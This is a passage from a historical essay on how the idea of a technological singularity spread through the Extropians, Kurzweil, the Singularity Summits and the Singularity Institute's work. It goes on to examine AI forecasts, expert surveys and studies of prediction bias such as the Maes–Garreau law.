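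The magazine's founders set up the Extropy Institute in 1992, and its email list soon mattered more than the magazine. Bostrom, who was active on the list as a graduate student, later recalled that many people first came across transhumanist views there in the mid-1990s. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which called in its declaration for forums where people could "rationally debate what needs to be done". The list did more to bring the idea critics and organisers than to publicise it, although Wired profiled the group.

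Fiction spread the idea further. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people wake from stasis in the far future to find humanity gone, and the likely cause is a singularity. Vinge explained in an afterword that he meant this as more than a plot device. By the early 2000s the idea constrained the whole genre. The critic Jo Walton observed that most science fiction writers now had to either set their stories after the singularity or explain why it had not happened. Charles Stross, who wrote several such novels, called it "the turd in the punchbowl of near-future SF". Novelists didn't need a date or evidence, so their readers took away Vinge's picture of a sudden break in history without Kurzweil's curves.

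### Kurzweil's books and Joy's alarm

Kurzweil added dates, charts and his reputation as an inventor to the idea. He set out his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), lectured widely, and ran a website, KurzweilAI.net. In February 2001, four years before the second book appeared, he posted a summary of it on the site, which he opened by promising $40 trillion to anyone who read and understood it. One subscriber to the Extropians' list admitted that the line had worked, and another copied the whole text to the list in case it disappeared from the web. Two days later, Kurzweil's site in turn republished an essay from the Extropians' website, an attack on an article by Bill Joy.

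Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In the autumn of 1998 he ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar, after both had spoken at the Telecosm technology conference. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Wired's cover story for April 2000, Joy (2000) dated his unease about the twenty-first century to that day and warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species. He feared these technologies precisely because he accepted that they were feasible. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a microbe or machine that copies itself can keep spreading after a single accident. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", under which researchers would give up work on self-replicating technologies.

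In their reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the Extropians called relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring the people who had already studied these questions. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that the developments were inevitable and should be met with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. If he was right, a country that stopped its research would only leave the work to others.

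But Kurzweil's growth model does not establish inevitability. It depends partly on the money and labour that people put into computing, which would shrink if a society relinquished the research. His curve records what happened while people wanted faster computers, so it cannot show that they would be unable to stop developing them.

Conference organisers began booking the two men together, Joy as the pessimist and Kurzweil as the optimist. Kurzweil wrote that he usually ended up defending Joy's view of what was feasible. When a Nobel prizewinner on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were 100 years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take that long at the current rate of progress, but said that acceleration would cut the time to 25 years.

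Joy probably helped Kurzweil's forecast more than another enthusiast could have, because he was an eminent engineer who believed in the future Kurzweil described even though he dreaded it. An audience watching the two of them would hear them argue about whether to welcome the machines but express little doubt that the machines were coming. Joy had not reached his view independently, however, since by his own account his alarm began with Kurzweil.

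### The Singularity Institute and the Summits

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its most visible public activity was sponsoring the Singularity Summit, a conference Kurzweil started with Tyler Emerson and the investor and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. The first was at Stanford University in 2006, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records one every year until 2012.

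Myers (2009) covered the fourth Summit for Forbes in *Machine Intelligence*. More than 800 people attended the event at the 92nd Street Y in New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498. If everyone paid full price, ticket sales came to about $400,000 before expenses. That was a large sum for the Institute, which raised $230,000 in its winter appeal of 2012–13. Thiel had by then given it more than $100,000.

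The crowd applauded wildly when Kurzweil came on stage. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because, they said, the singularity was vital to their work in long-term investment. But one of the crowd's favourite talks was about self-driving cars, with videos of robot vehicles built for a US military competition. The philosopher David Chalmers also spoke, and in 2010 he published a long paper arguing that the case for a singularity deserved serious attention. The Summits gave the idea some academic standing, which it had not gained from the email list or the novels.

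Many computer scientists paid no attention. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. "We don't think about it," he said. Rabkin was describing only his own acquaintances, but they were researchers at a leading department, and they did not discuss an idea that some investors were planning around.

The Institute chose intelligence amplification as the theme of the following year's Summit. In the press release, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, called it "the other route to the Singularity". The speakers included Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of grey parrots, Joe Tsien, who had engineered smarter mice, Steve Mann, who made wearable computers, and James Randi. When a reader asked online whether Randi was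 a singularitarian, another doubted it and added that many people who went to the Summits did not think the singularity was imminent. Ticket sales are therefore better evidence of curiosity about the idea than of belief in it.

### A university, two films and the newspapers

Kurzweil also co-founded Singularity University. Becker dates the founding to 2008, but *Ray Kurzweil*, an interview by Sirius and Orca (2009) for the transhumanist magazine h+, dates it to 2009. Google, NASA's Ames Research Center and the software company Autodesk supported it. It offered short courses, lasting from three days to ten weeks, on subjects such as biotechnology, robotics and finance. The Summits had offered the public a weekend of talks, whereas Singularity University marketed its courses to entrepreneurs and executives as a way to get ahead of accelerating change and profit from it, or use it to do good.

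In June 2009 two films were on the way. *Transcendent Man* was a documentary about Kurzweil's life, and he wrote, directed and acted in *The Singularity Is Near: A True Story about the Future*. *The Singularity backlash*, a blog post from that month, predicted that the films would carry the idea into the mainstream and raised concerns about the reception. Newsweek had already asked whether the singularity was the next leap in human evolution "or just one man's midlife crisis writ large". The blogger, who thought Kurzweil's strong version improbable, feared that people who turned against the idea's famous spokesman would also dismiss more modest claims about accelerating change.

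General newspapers and magazines took up the subject in earnest over the next two years. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had devoted an issue to it in 2008, mostly for technical readers. In June 2010 the New York Times ran "Merely Human? That's So Yesterday" by Ashlee Vance on the front page of its business section. The article opened at Singularity University, where about 40 people were taking a nine-day, $15,000 course. Google co-founder Sergey Brin joined them through a robot that he steered from miles away, with his face on its screen.

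In Scientific American, the science journalist John Horgan called the Times feature an "enormous puff piece" about what he termed a cult. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, found it credulous and notable mainly for its length and venue. The journal also reported that people at a transhumanist conference at Harvard kept excitedly mentioning the article simply because it was in the Times. Reason's *The Singularity Goes Mainstream* treated the coverage itself as news.

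Singularity University was also dissatisfied with the article. In *The New York Times explained*, a post on the university's blog, Ismael (2010) accepted that the article was accurate but complained that its narrow focus on the singularity might lead readers away from the school's purpose. He wrote that this purpose was to apply accelerating technologies to global problems, and that it had attracted applicants from 85 countries.

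In February 2011 Time put the singularity on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for that year based on his forecasts about computing and machine intelligence, not about human lifespan.

### Three answers to one question

At the 2010 Summit, Hank Campbell, the founder of the website Science 2.0, asked three people what the singularity was and got three different answers. One expected a cure for death, or at least for ageing, another described a merger of people and machines, and the third spoke of a leap in intelligence. Three conversations are too few to show what attendees generally believed. The leap in intelligence is Good's and Vinge's idea, and the merger is Kurzweil's account of how people would keep up with it. Curing death was not among the three claims Yudkowsky had separated in 2007. Some people expected it as a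 benefit of the singularity, but by 2010 at least one person at the conference took it for the singularity itself.

Campbell blamed the organisers' need to be inclusive. A movement that hopes to fund research by selling tickets and books cannot easily turn away enthusiasts with weaker evidence. He found the claims about ageing the least convincing, partly because some of their proponents told him that established scientists were suppressing data. He noted that other speakers were doing ordinary science on touch and the brain. A newcomer would have struggled to tell which parts of the programme depended on which others.

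Beck's book *Cowards* (2012) brought the mixture to an audience that few AI researchers had addressed. A post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, reproduced its last chapter, "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". The chapter treated Kurzweil's definition of the singularity as rather vague and preferred the "older, more precise notion" of an intelligence explosion. It cited papers by Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and others at the Institute, and a sidebar warned that no AI anyone then knew how to build would want the same things as people. But the chapter also promised the end of suffering and death, and it in effect turned an argument for careful research into one for smaller government by warning that politicians who increased the public's dependence on government were trying to hold progress back.

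Some LessWrong readers were glad that Beck, a popular author, had made the subject easier to discuss, while others disliked his politics too much to welcome his support. One commenter suggested that if serious attention proved harmful, the people involved could always put on clown noses and talk about the "geek rapture".

### Optimists, worriers and a change of name

By then Kurzweil and the Institute, partners in the Summits, had different attitudes to the same forecast. Vassar told Forbes that people living after the singularity would be as powerless as jellyfish are today. At the 2010 Summit, according to Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010*, he predicted that his listeners and everyone they loved would either die at the hands of robots or live forever. Kurzweil expected humans to merge with their technology and become the superior minds of the future.

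Kurzweil was less complacent than his reputation suggested. He told Sirius and Orca that his vision was not utopian and that Joy had expressed the concerns best. He was also helping the US Army plan a rapid response to biological viruses. He thought the dangers of biotechnology had technical remedies, but said "there's no purely technical solution to a so-called unfriendly AI", because no added software could make up for bad goals. For AI he recommended ethical standards modelled on the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists had drawn up for genetic engineering.

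The Institute agreed that everything depended on the machine's goals, but disagreed about what would happen if developers simply did their best. It thought a powerful AI would probably end up with the wrong goals unless researchers first solved some hard mathematical problems. Guidelines could not help much, because nobody yet knew what a developer who wanted to be careful should do.

This disagreement affected the value of publicity. Telling as many people as possible makes sense if the singularity will probably go well, since they can then prepare, but if the outcome depends on an unsolved problem, it is more useful to reach a few people who can work on it. In November 2012 the Institute brought four people together for a week, among them Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, to work on how a system can reason about its own reasoning. Löb's theorem, a standard result in logic, implies that a consistent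 formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a difficulty for a machine that has to decide whether to trust a rewritten version of itself. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) reported that the four had found that a logic using probabilities could avoid many paradoxes of self-reference. They had not yet explored whether it would also get round Löb's theorem.

A month after that workshop, Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the Institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. The choice of name reflected a change of audience. In a market survey, researchers had told the Institute that they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. The Institute had already moved its rationality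 training to a separate organisation, and it now described its activities as "a singular focus on research". Its new website said it was moving away from "movement-building". Its head of public communications, who had worked on the Summits for years, left that January.

Its researchers had already begun to avoid the word, and one paper Beck cited is called "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader approved of the new name because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

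### How DeepMind found its first investor

The Summits' most consequential result came from a private introduction. Demis Hassabis, a British games designer and neuroscientist, and Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher, both spoke at the Summit in 2010, the year they founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, says that Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for seed capital, and that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel.

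Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), drawing on a New York Times report, describes a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis, a chess prodigy, knew that Thiel loved the game and talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. It was the company's first significant investment and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million.

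The two accounts are consistent, though both probably rest on what the participants remembered years later. Hassabis said he had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so the meeting was not luck. He already had the ambition and the plan, and the Summit gave him a way to reach a rich man who took the ambition seriously. He might have found another backer, but few investors were willing to fund general AI in London in 2010.

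Later accounts sometimes credit Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who also worried about AI, with part of this first investment. Tallinn corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Hassabis was still using the term "singularity" in June 2026, when he told an audience at Stanford's business school that people would one day see the present as "the foothills of the singularity" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

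### Whether publicity made advanced AI seem inevitable

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford, traces the excitement and alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT to Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, he writes that they "prepared the way by seeding discussion in the public sphere across many years". He thinks the sceptics' case spread less widely because it made a duller story.

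That is plausible, but he offers no count of articles or readers to support it. He also places Kurzweil's singularity around 2030, when Kurzweil's date was 2045. Newsweek, Scientific American and IEEE Spectrum all gave the critics space, but the critics had no annual conference, school or pair of films devoted to the view that the singularity would not happen.

Fisher and Severini argue in more detail that singularitarian thinking supplied the pattern for later claims that AI must transform society, even those made by people who disown the movement. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman distances himself from the singularity but still reasons from the growth of computer hardware to runaway technical change in general. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the coming change unstoppable.

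The resemblance is real, but it does not prove that one came from the other. Anyone impressed by a steep curve may extend it, and the historian Henry Adams, whom Fisher and Severini themselves cite, did so with coal decades before anyone spoke of a technological singularity.

Fisher and Severini's best evidence concerns surveys. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls of experts to conclude that human-level AI was likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini reply that singularitarian ideas had probably shaped the experts' answers. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and in one survey only 31 per cent of the people approached replied. These figures are good reasons to doubt that the sample represented AI researchers as a whole, but they do not show where the respondents got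 their opinions. Someone who had spent years building learning systems might have expected rapid progress without reading Kurzweil.

Influence on a small number of powerful people is easier to show. In 2012 Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering, at the personal invitation of its chief executive, Larry Page. Becker quotes Jaron Lanier as saying that for many leading technologists these ideas are "guiding principles, not just amusements". Lanier knew the people he was describing and, as a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, had no interest in flattering the movement.

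Fisher and Severini also suggest that belief in transformative AI helps to bring it about, because anyone who thinks it is coming has a reason to build it first. Vinge had made much the same point in 1993. Thiel's reported motive for backing DeepMind does not fit this argument. According to another review of Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable backing the company in 2010 partly because so few others would, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. If so, DeepMind got its first money partly because most investors did not yet think advanced AI was inevitable.

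## Which dates were predicted, and for what

Forecasters in the 1990s and 2000s predicted thinking machines for dates ranging from 2005 to beyond 2100, and some said they would never come. But the forecasters were often dating different events. Some meant hardware parity, when a computer has as much raw processing power as a brain. Others meant a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Others meant human-level AI, superintelligence, or the merging of people with their machines. One person could therefore give several dates without contradiction. Kurzweil, for example, predicted hardware parity for 2023, a machine that passes the Turing test for 2029 and the singularity for 2045.

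### When computers would match the brain

Many of the other dates rested on Hans Moravec's estimates of the brain's computing power, which he revised several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1970s he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second and thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that fast in ten years. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and he expected a supercomputer to take twenty years. In the mid-1980s he raised his estimate of the brain to 10^13 and predicted a $10,000 computer of that power by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it again, to 10^14, but computing had become cheaper so quickly that he now expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by about 2030.

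He thus moved his predicted date back by about 45 years, further into the future. The trend he charted in 1974 had the price of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the higher estimate of the brain's computing power would explain only about ten years of the delay. Much of the rest came from his no longer expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, derived the figure of 10^14 instructions per second from the retina, whose job engineers had learned to imitate. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 10^14. As a check, Moravec noted that the chess computer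 Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of that speed. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little, because nobody had measured that fraction.

Moravec expected the largest supercomputers to reach 10^14 within a decade, but he did not think anyone would use them to imitate a person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". So his forecast for the 2020s was about cheap machines. It was also only about hardware, since he predicted in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with brains of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

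*How Long Before Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998) took Moravec's figure as its lower bound. Bostrom thought the rest of the brain might need even less computing than the retina suggests, because evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks like edge detection more thoroughly than higher-level ones. He calculated an upper bound of roughly 10^17 by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

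Bostrom also made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning methods by 2012. From these estimates he built a case for superintelligence in the first third of the century. In 2005 he added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case for the date and that he gave superintelligence by 2033 a probability of less than 50 per cent, so 2033 was not his forecast.

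### When machines would think

How soon a machine mind would follow fast enough hardware depended on how many new ideas the software needed. Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. McCarthy joked that AI still lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) argue in *How We're Predicting AI* that people can forecast fairly well how long a job will take if it needs only money and work, but are bad at forecasting insights. A forecast that predicts AI directly from Moore's law is therefore sound only if its author has shown that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in number theory that they guessed would not be proved soon.

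Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years to avoid a deadline that could keep moving, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years.

People who planned to build the machines themselves gave some of the earliest dates. In 2001 the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky led the research, guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending on funding. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also worked with the Institute, argued in 2006 that a good singularity was possible within ten years if people tried hard enough. Armstrong and Sotala class statements like Goertzel's as plans, which promise success only if someone carries them out. A plan that nobody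 funds properly is never fairly tested, so a missed date does not count against it the way it does against Good's or Vinge's forecast.

| Who | When stated | Date or range | Event predicted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J. R. Lucas, philosopher | 1961 | Never | A machine equal to the human mind | Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems |
| Good | 1965 | By 2000, "more probable than not" | An ultraintelligent machine | Personal judgement |
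| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence by any route | Steady improvement in hardware |
| Bostrom | 1997 | 2004 to 2024 | Hardware parity in the fastest supercomputers | Moore's law and two estimates of the brain |
| Bostrom | 1997 | By 2033, as a case and not a forecast | Superintelligence | Hardware parity plus progress in neuroscience |
| Moravec | 1998 | 2020s | Hardware parity in cheap machines | The retina and the falling price of computing |
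| Moravec | 1999 | By 2050 | Robots that start to rival human intelligence | The same hardware, plus progress in robotics |
| Singularity Institute | 2001 | 2005 to 2020 | Its own AI surpassing humans | Its research plan |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | A machine that passes the Turing test | His computing curve and reverse-engineering of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | The singularity | The same curve, carried further |
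| Goertzel | 2006 | By 2016, given enough effort | A singularity that goes well | His research plan |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | 2007 | About 2040 | An "Omega point" | Shrinking gaps between historical breakthroughs |

Vinge and Kurzweil roughly agreed on when machines would catch up with people, but they used "singularity" for different events. Vinge used it for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he expected by 2030. Kurzweil expected a machine at human level by 2029 but put the singularity in 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005. He thought people would have merged with their machines by then, though his prediction for 2029 did not depend on that.

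Vinge and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about how soon the Singularity would follow human-level AI. Vinge thought it might take hardly any time, while Kurzweil allowed sixteen years. Kurzweil and Moravec both expected brain-scale hardware to cost $1,000 in the 2020s or by about 2030, but Moravec expected machines that think like people about twenty years later than Kurzweil did.

Other forecasts are hard to compare. Armstrong and Sotala remark that a reader has to study Schmidhuber's paper carefully to find out what would count as an Omega point. According to *Just 50 years*, a comment in an online discussion, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave 2025 as his "mode", or single most likely year, for human-level AI. This differs from the year by which a forecaster thinks success more likely than not, which is usually later because the forecast can allow for long delays but not for arrival in the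 past. Bostrom (2000) made a looser claim in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, that human-level AI "might well appear" within half a century.

### What experts told the pollsters

Conference organisers collected opinions from people who had published no date. In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that launched AI as a field, and the audience voted using wireless handsets. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported some of the votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with their own survey of 2012–13. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) questioned people at AGI-09 for *How Long Till Human-Level AI*. AGI-09 was a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build a machine with general abilities rather than one for a single task. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled a January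 2011 conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.

| Survey | Who answered | Event in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 voters in the audience | Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later than that, 41% never |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 attendees | A machine passes the Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 (median) |
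| Oxford, 2011 | 35 attendees, about 41% of those asked | A machine can replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% chance by 2050 (median) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people in four groups | A machine can do most human professions as well as a typical human | 50% chance by 2040 (median) |

The Dartmouth audience looks far more sceptical than the others, partly because of who attended. It included every living participant of the 1956 workshop and many academics who did not work on general AI. But *AI@50 Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, cites Luke Muehlhauser's warning that many of the voters were probably students. He also suspected that some took the question to include consciousness.

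Another vote from the same day supports that suspicion. The organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 110 voters, 46 per cent said within 50 years and only 14 per cent said never. Counting all 13 missing voters as "never" would raise that share to 23 per cent, still far below the 41 per cent who thought machines would never simulate "every other aspect" of intelligence. Many people in the room apparently expected a machine that could think but not reproduce everything about a human mind.

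The 21 people surveyed at AGI-09, a conference about building general AI, gave median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of AI passing the Turing test. Seventeen of them were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* therefore considers them expert, but probably selected for optimism because they had chosen to attend the conference. The survey was not anonymous, and its first author was a leading advocate of AGI, which may have discouraged pessimistic answers.

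Respondents at AGI-09 also disagreed about which ability would come first. Their median estimates of when a machine would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching each level were 2030 for doing as well at school as a nine-year-old and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel prize. One respondent expected a Nobel-level machine before one that passed the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide its superior abilities and fake human failings. Another pointed out that advances in language processing might let a program pass a child's school exam without being as intelligent as a child.

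Even "passing the Turing test" could mean different things. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30 per cent of the time in a five-minute conversation. When participants at AGI-09 asked which version to consider, the organisers suggested an hour-long test, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute one with tricks.

Goertzel and colleagues said their results broadly agreed with those of AI@50 and of the futurist Bruce Klein's 2007 online poll, which drew 888 replies. They wrote that all three suggested that significant numbers of informed people thought human-level AI likely around the middle of the century or sooner. The AI@50 vote does not support this, since more than four-fifths of the voters chose "more than 50 years" or "never". "More than 50 years" was also the most common answer when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled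 67 computer scientists in 1972 about machines with adult human intelligence.

At Oxford, the middle half of the answers for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents implied that it was impossible. The median for a 90 per cent chance was 2150, 75 years later than the AGI-09 figure for the Turing test, but the Oxford question set a higher standard that included scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. Respondents also had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress, so their dates are conditional forecasts.

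Sandberg and Bostrom warned that their respondents were self-selected and that some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. They found no significant differences between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics on the questions they compared. This might be because the disciplines see the subject similarly, or equally because of the kind of people who attend a conference on machine intelligence. In *When will we get our robot overlords*, Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), wrote that people who answer such surveys "seem to have a fairly similar mental model".

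Müller and Bostrom's later survey is the best measure of how much selection mattered, because it put the same questions to different groups. The median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The AGI group gave a median probability of 90 per cent that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of reaching the human level, while the most-cited authors gave 50 per cent. Only 29 of the 100 authors replied, compared with 65 per cent of the AGI group, and people who thought the subject foolish had little reason to respond. The medians also exclude anyone who answered "never", as 28 of the 170 respondents did when asked for a 90 per cent date.

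### Just in time for the forecaster

Some sceptics thought the dates reflected the forecasters' hopes more than the technology. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive in the latest year they can expect to be alive to enjoy it.

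Kelly heard the story from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Maes had listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer). She found that each predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that nobody kept the data. Kelly's own small search for singularity predictions supported only the weaker claim that many people expect the event within their lifetimes, as would any thirty-year-old who predicts it in thirty years.

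Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, and Sotala, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, tested the law on a larger collection. The Institute's researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range and the stated year when the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. For 55 of the predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster would die.

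Of the 55 predicted dates, 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about nine or ten would have fallen there by chance, so the excess is tiny. AI Impacts used an edited version of the same data to check whether older forecasters predicted shorter waits. If people chose dates in the last years of their own lives, a forecaster aged thirty would predict a wait of about fifty years and one aged sixty about twenty, so there would be a strong negative correlation between age and predicted wait. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

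These tests count against the law for human-level AI but not for uploading, the subject of Maes's survey. Forecasters have more reason for wishful thinking about uploading because it might save them from death directly. How well Kurzweil fits the law depends on which event is chosen. He was born in 1948 and would be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, which fits the law well, but he would be 97 in 2045, his date for the singularity.

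### The pull of twenty years

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One possible explanation is that a forecaster who chooses that distance can claim to be working on something important without much risk of being proved wrong before retirement. The pattern may also come from how Armstrong converted statements into dates. "Within forty years" can become a prediction of twenty years if the reader treats it as a range and takes the midpoint. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* generally treats such phrases as end dates, and its median waiting time is 30 years.

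The two researchers also took the wide spread of the dates, with gaps of fifty years between experts, as strong evidence that experts were not forecasting well. Some of that spread arises because the dates refer to different events. When a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence, or only for a partial AI, Armstrong used it unchanged as the date for human-level AI. He noted that the two kinds were about equally common. That balance keeps the average from shifting much but doesn't reduce the spread.

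Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. The 62 "experts" were people who had relied on expert intuition, their own or someone else's, and the 33 "non-experts" included experts who had given reasons. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Brooks and Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations.

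| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers' predictions are closer to those of futurists than to those of other AI researchers, and people outside all three groups expected a much longer wait.

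Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed predictions does not depend on the misread column. They found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had placed AI about as many years away as the rest, and they suspected that newer forecasts shared the same biases. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had arrived, which excludes nearly all the long-range ones. Their observation that AI forecasters get almost no feedback is a stronger reason for doubt. Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day, but someone who predicts AI in twenty years must wait twenty years to do so.

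AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction often gave an earlier date than similar people who answered surveys, sometimes by a decade or more. Such a gap would arise if people with startling views were keener to publish them. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date by which human-level AI would be more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers had probably thought harder about the question than most of their colleagues, but people who expected human-level AI to take a century also had little reason to enter the field. The two effects cannot be separated using the surveys or the collected predictions.

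## What was promised for the human body and mind

Writers on the singularity promised that brain implants would make people cleverer, microscopic robots would repair the body from inside, medicine would stop ageing, and computers would run copies of human minds. Progress on one of these promises is weak evidence for the others. For example, an implant that lets a paralysed woman speak does not make it more likely that people will live to 150.

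### Brain implants and other aids to thought

Kurzweil thought that merging with machines, which he expected by 2045, would make people "vastly smarter". In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, an extract from a later book, Kurzweil (2024) described how this would work. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles language and reasoning, would work with faster digital models of itself in the cloud. The digital part would grow exponentially and eventually do most of the thinking.

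Several speakers at the 2010 Singularity Summit on intelligence amplification worked on much smaller improvements. The press release in Foresight Institute's *Join us at Singularity Summit, Aug. 14-15 on intelligence augmentation* (2010) lists a talk by Allan Snyder of the University of Sydney on enhancing narrow mental abilities by sending magnetic pulses through the skull. It also reports that Steve Mann's wearable computers, which like Snyder's method required no surgery, had almost 100,000 users.

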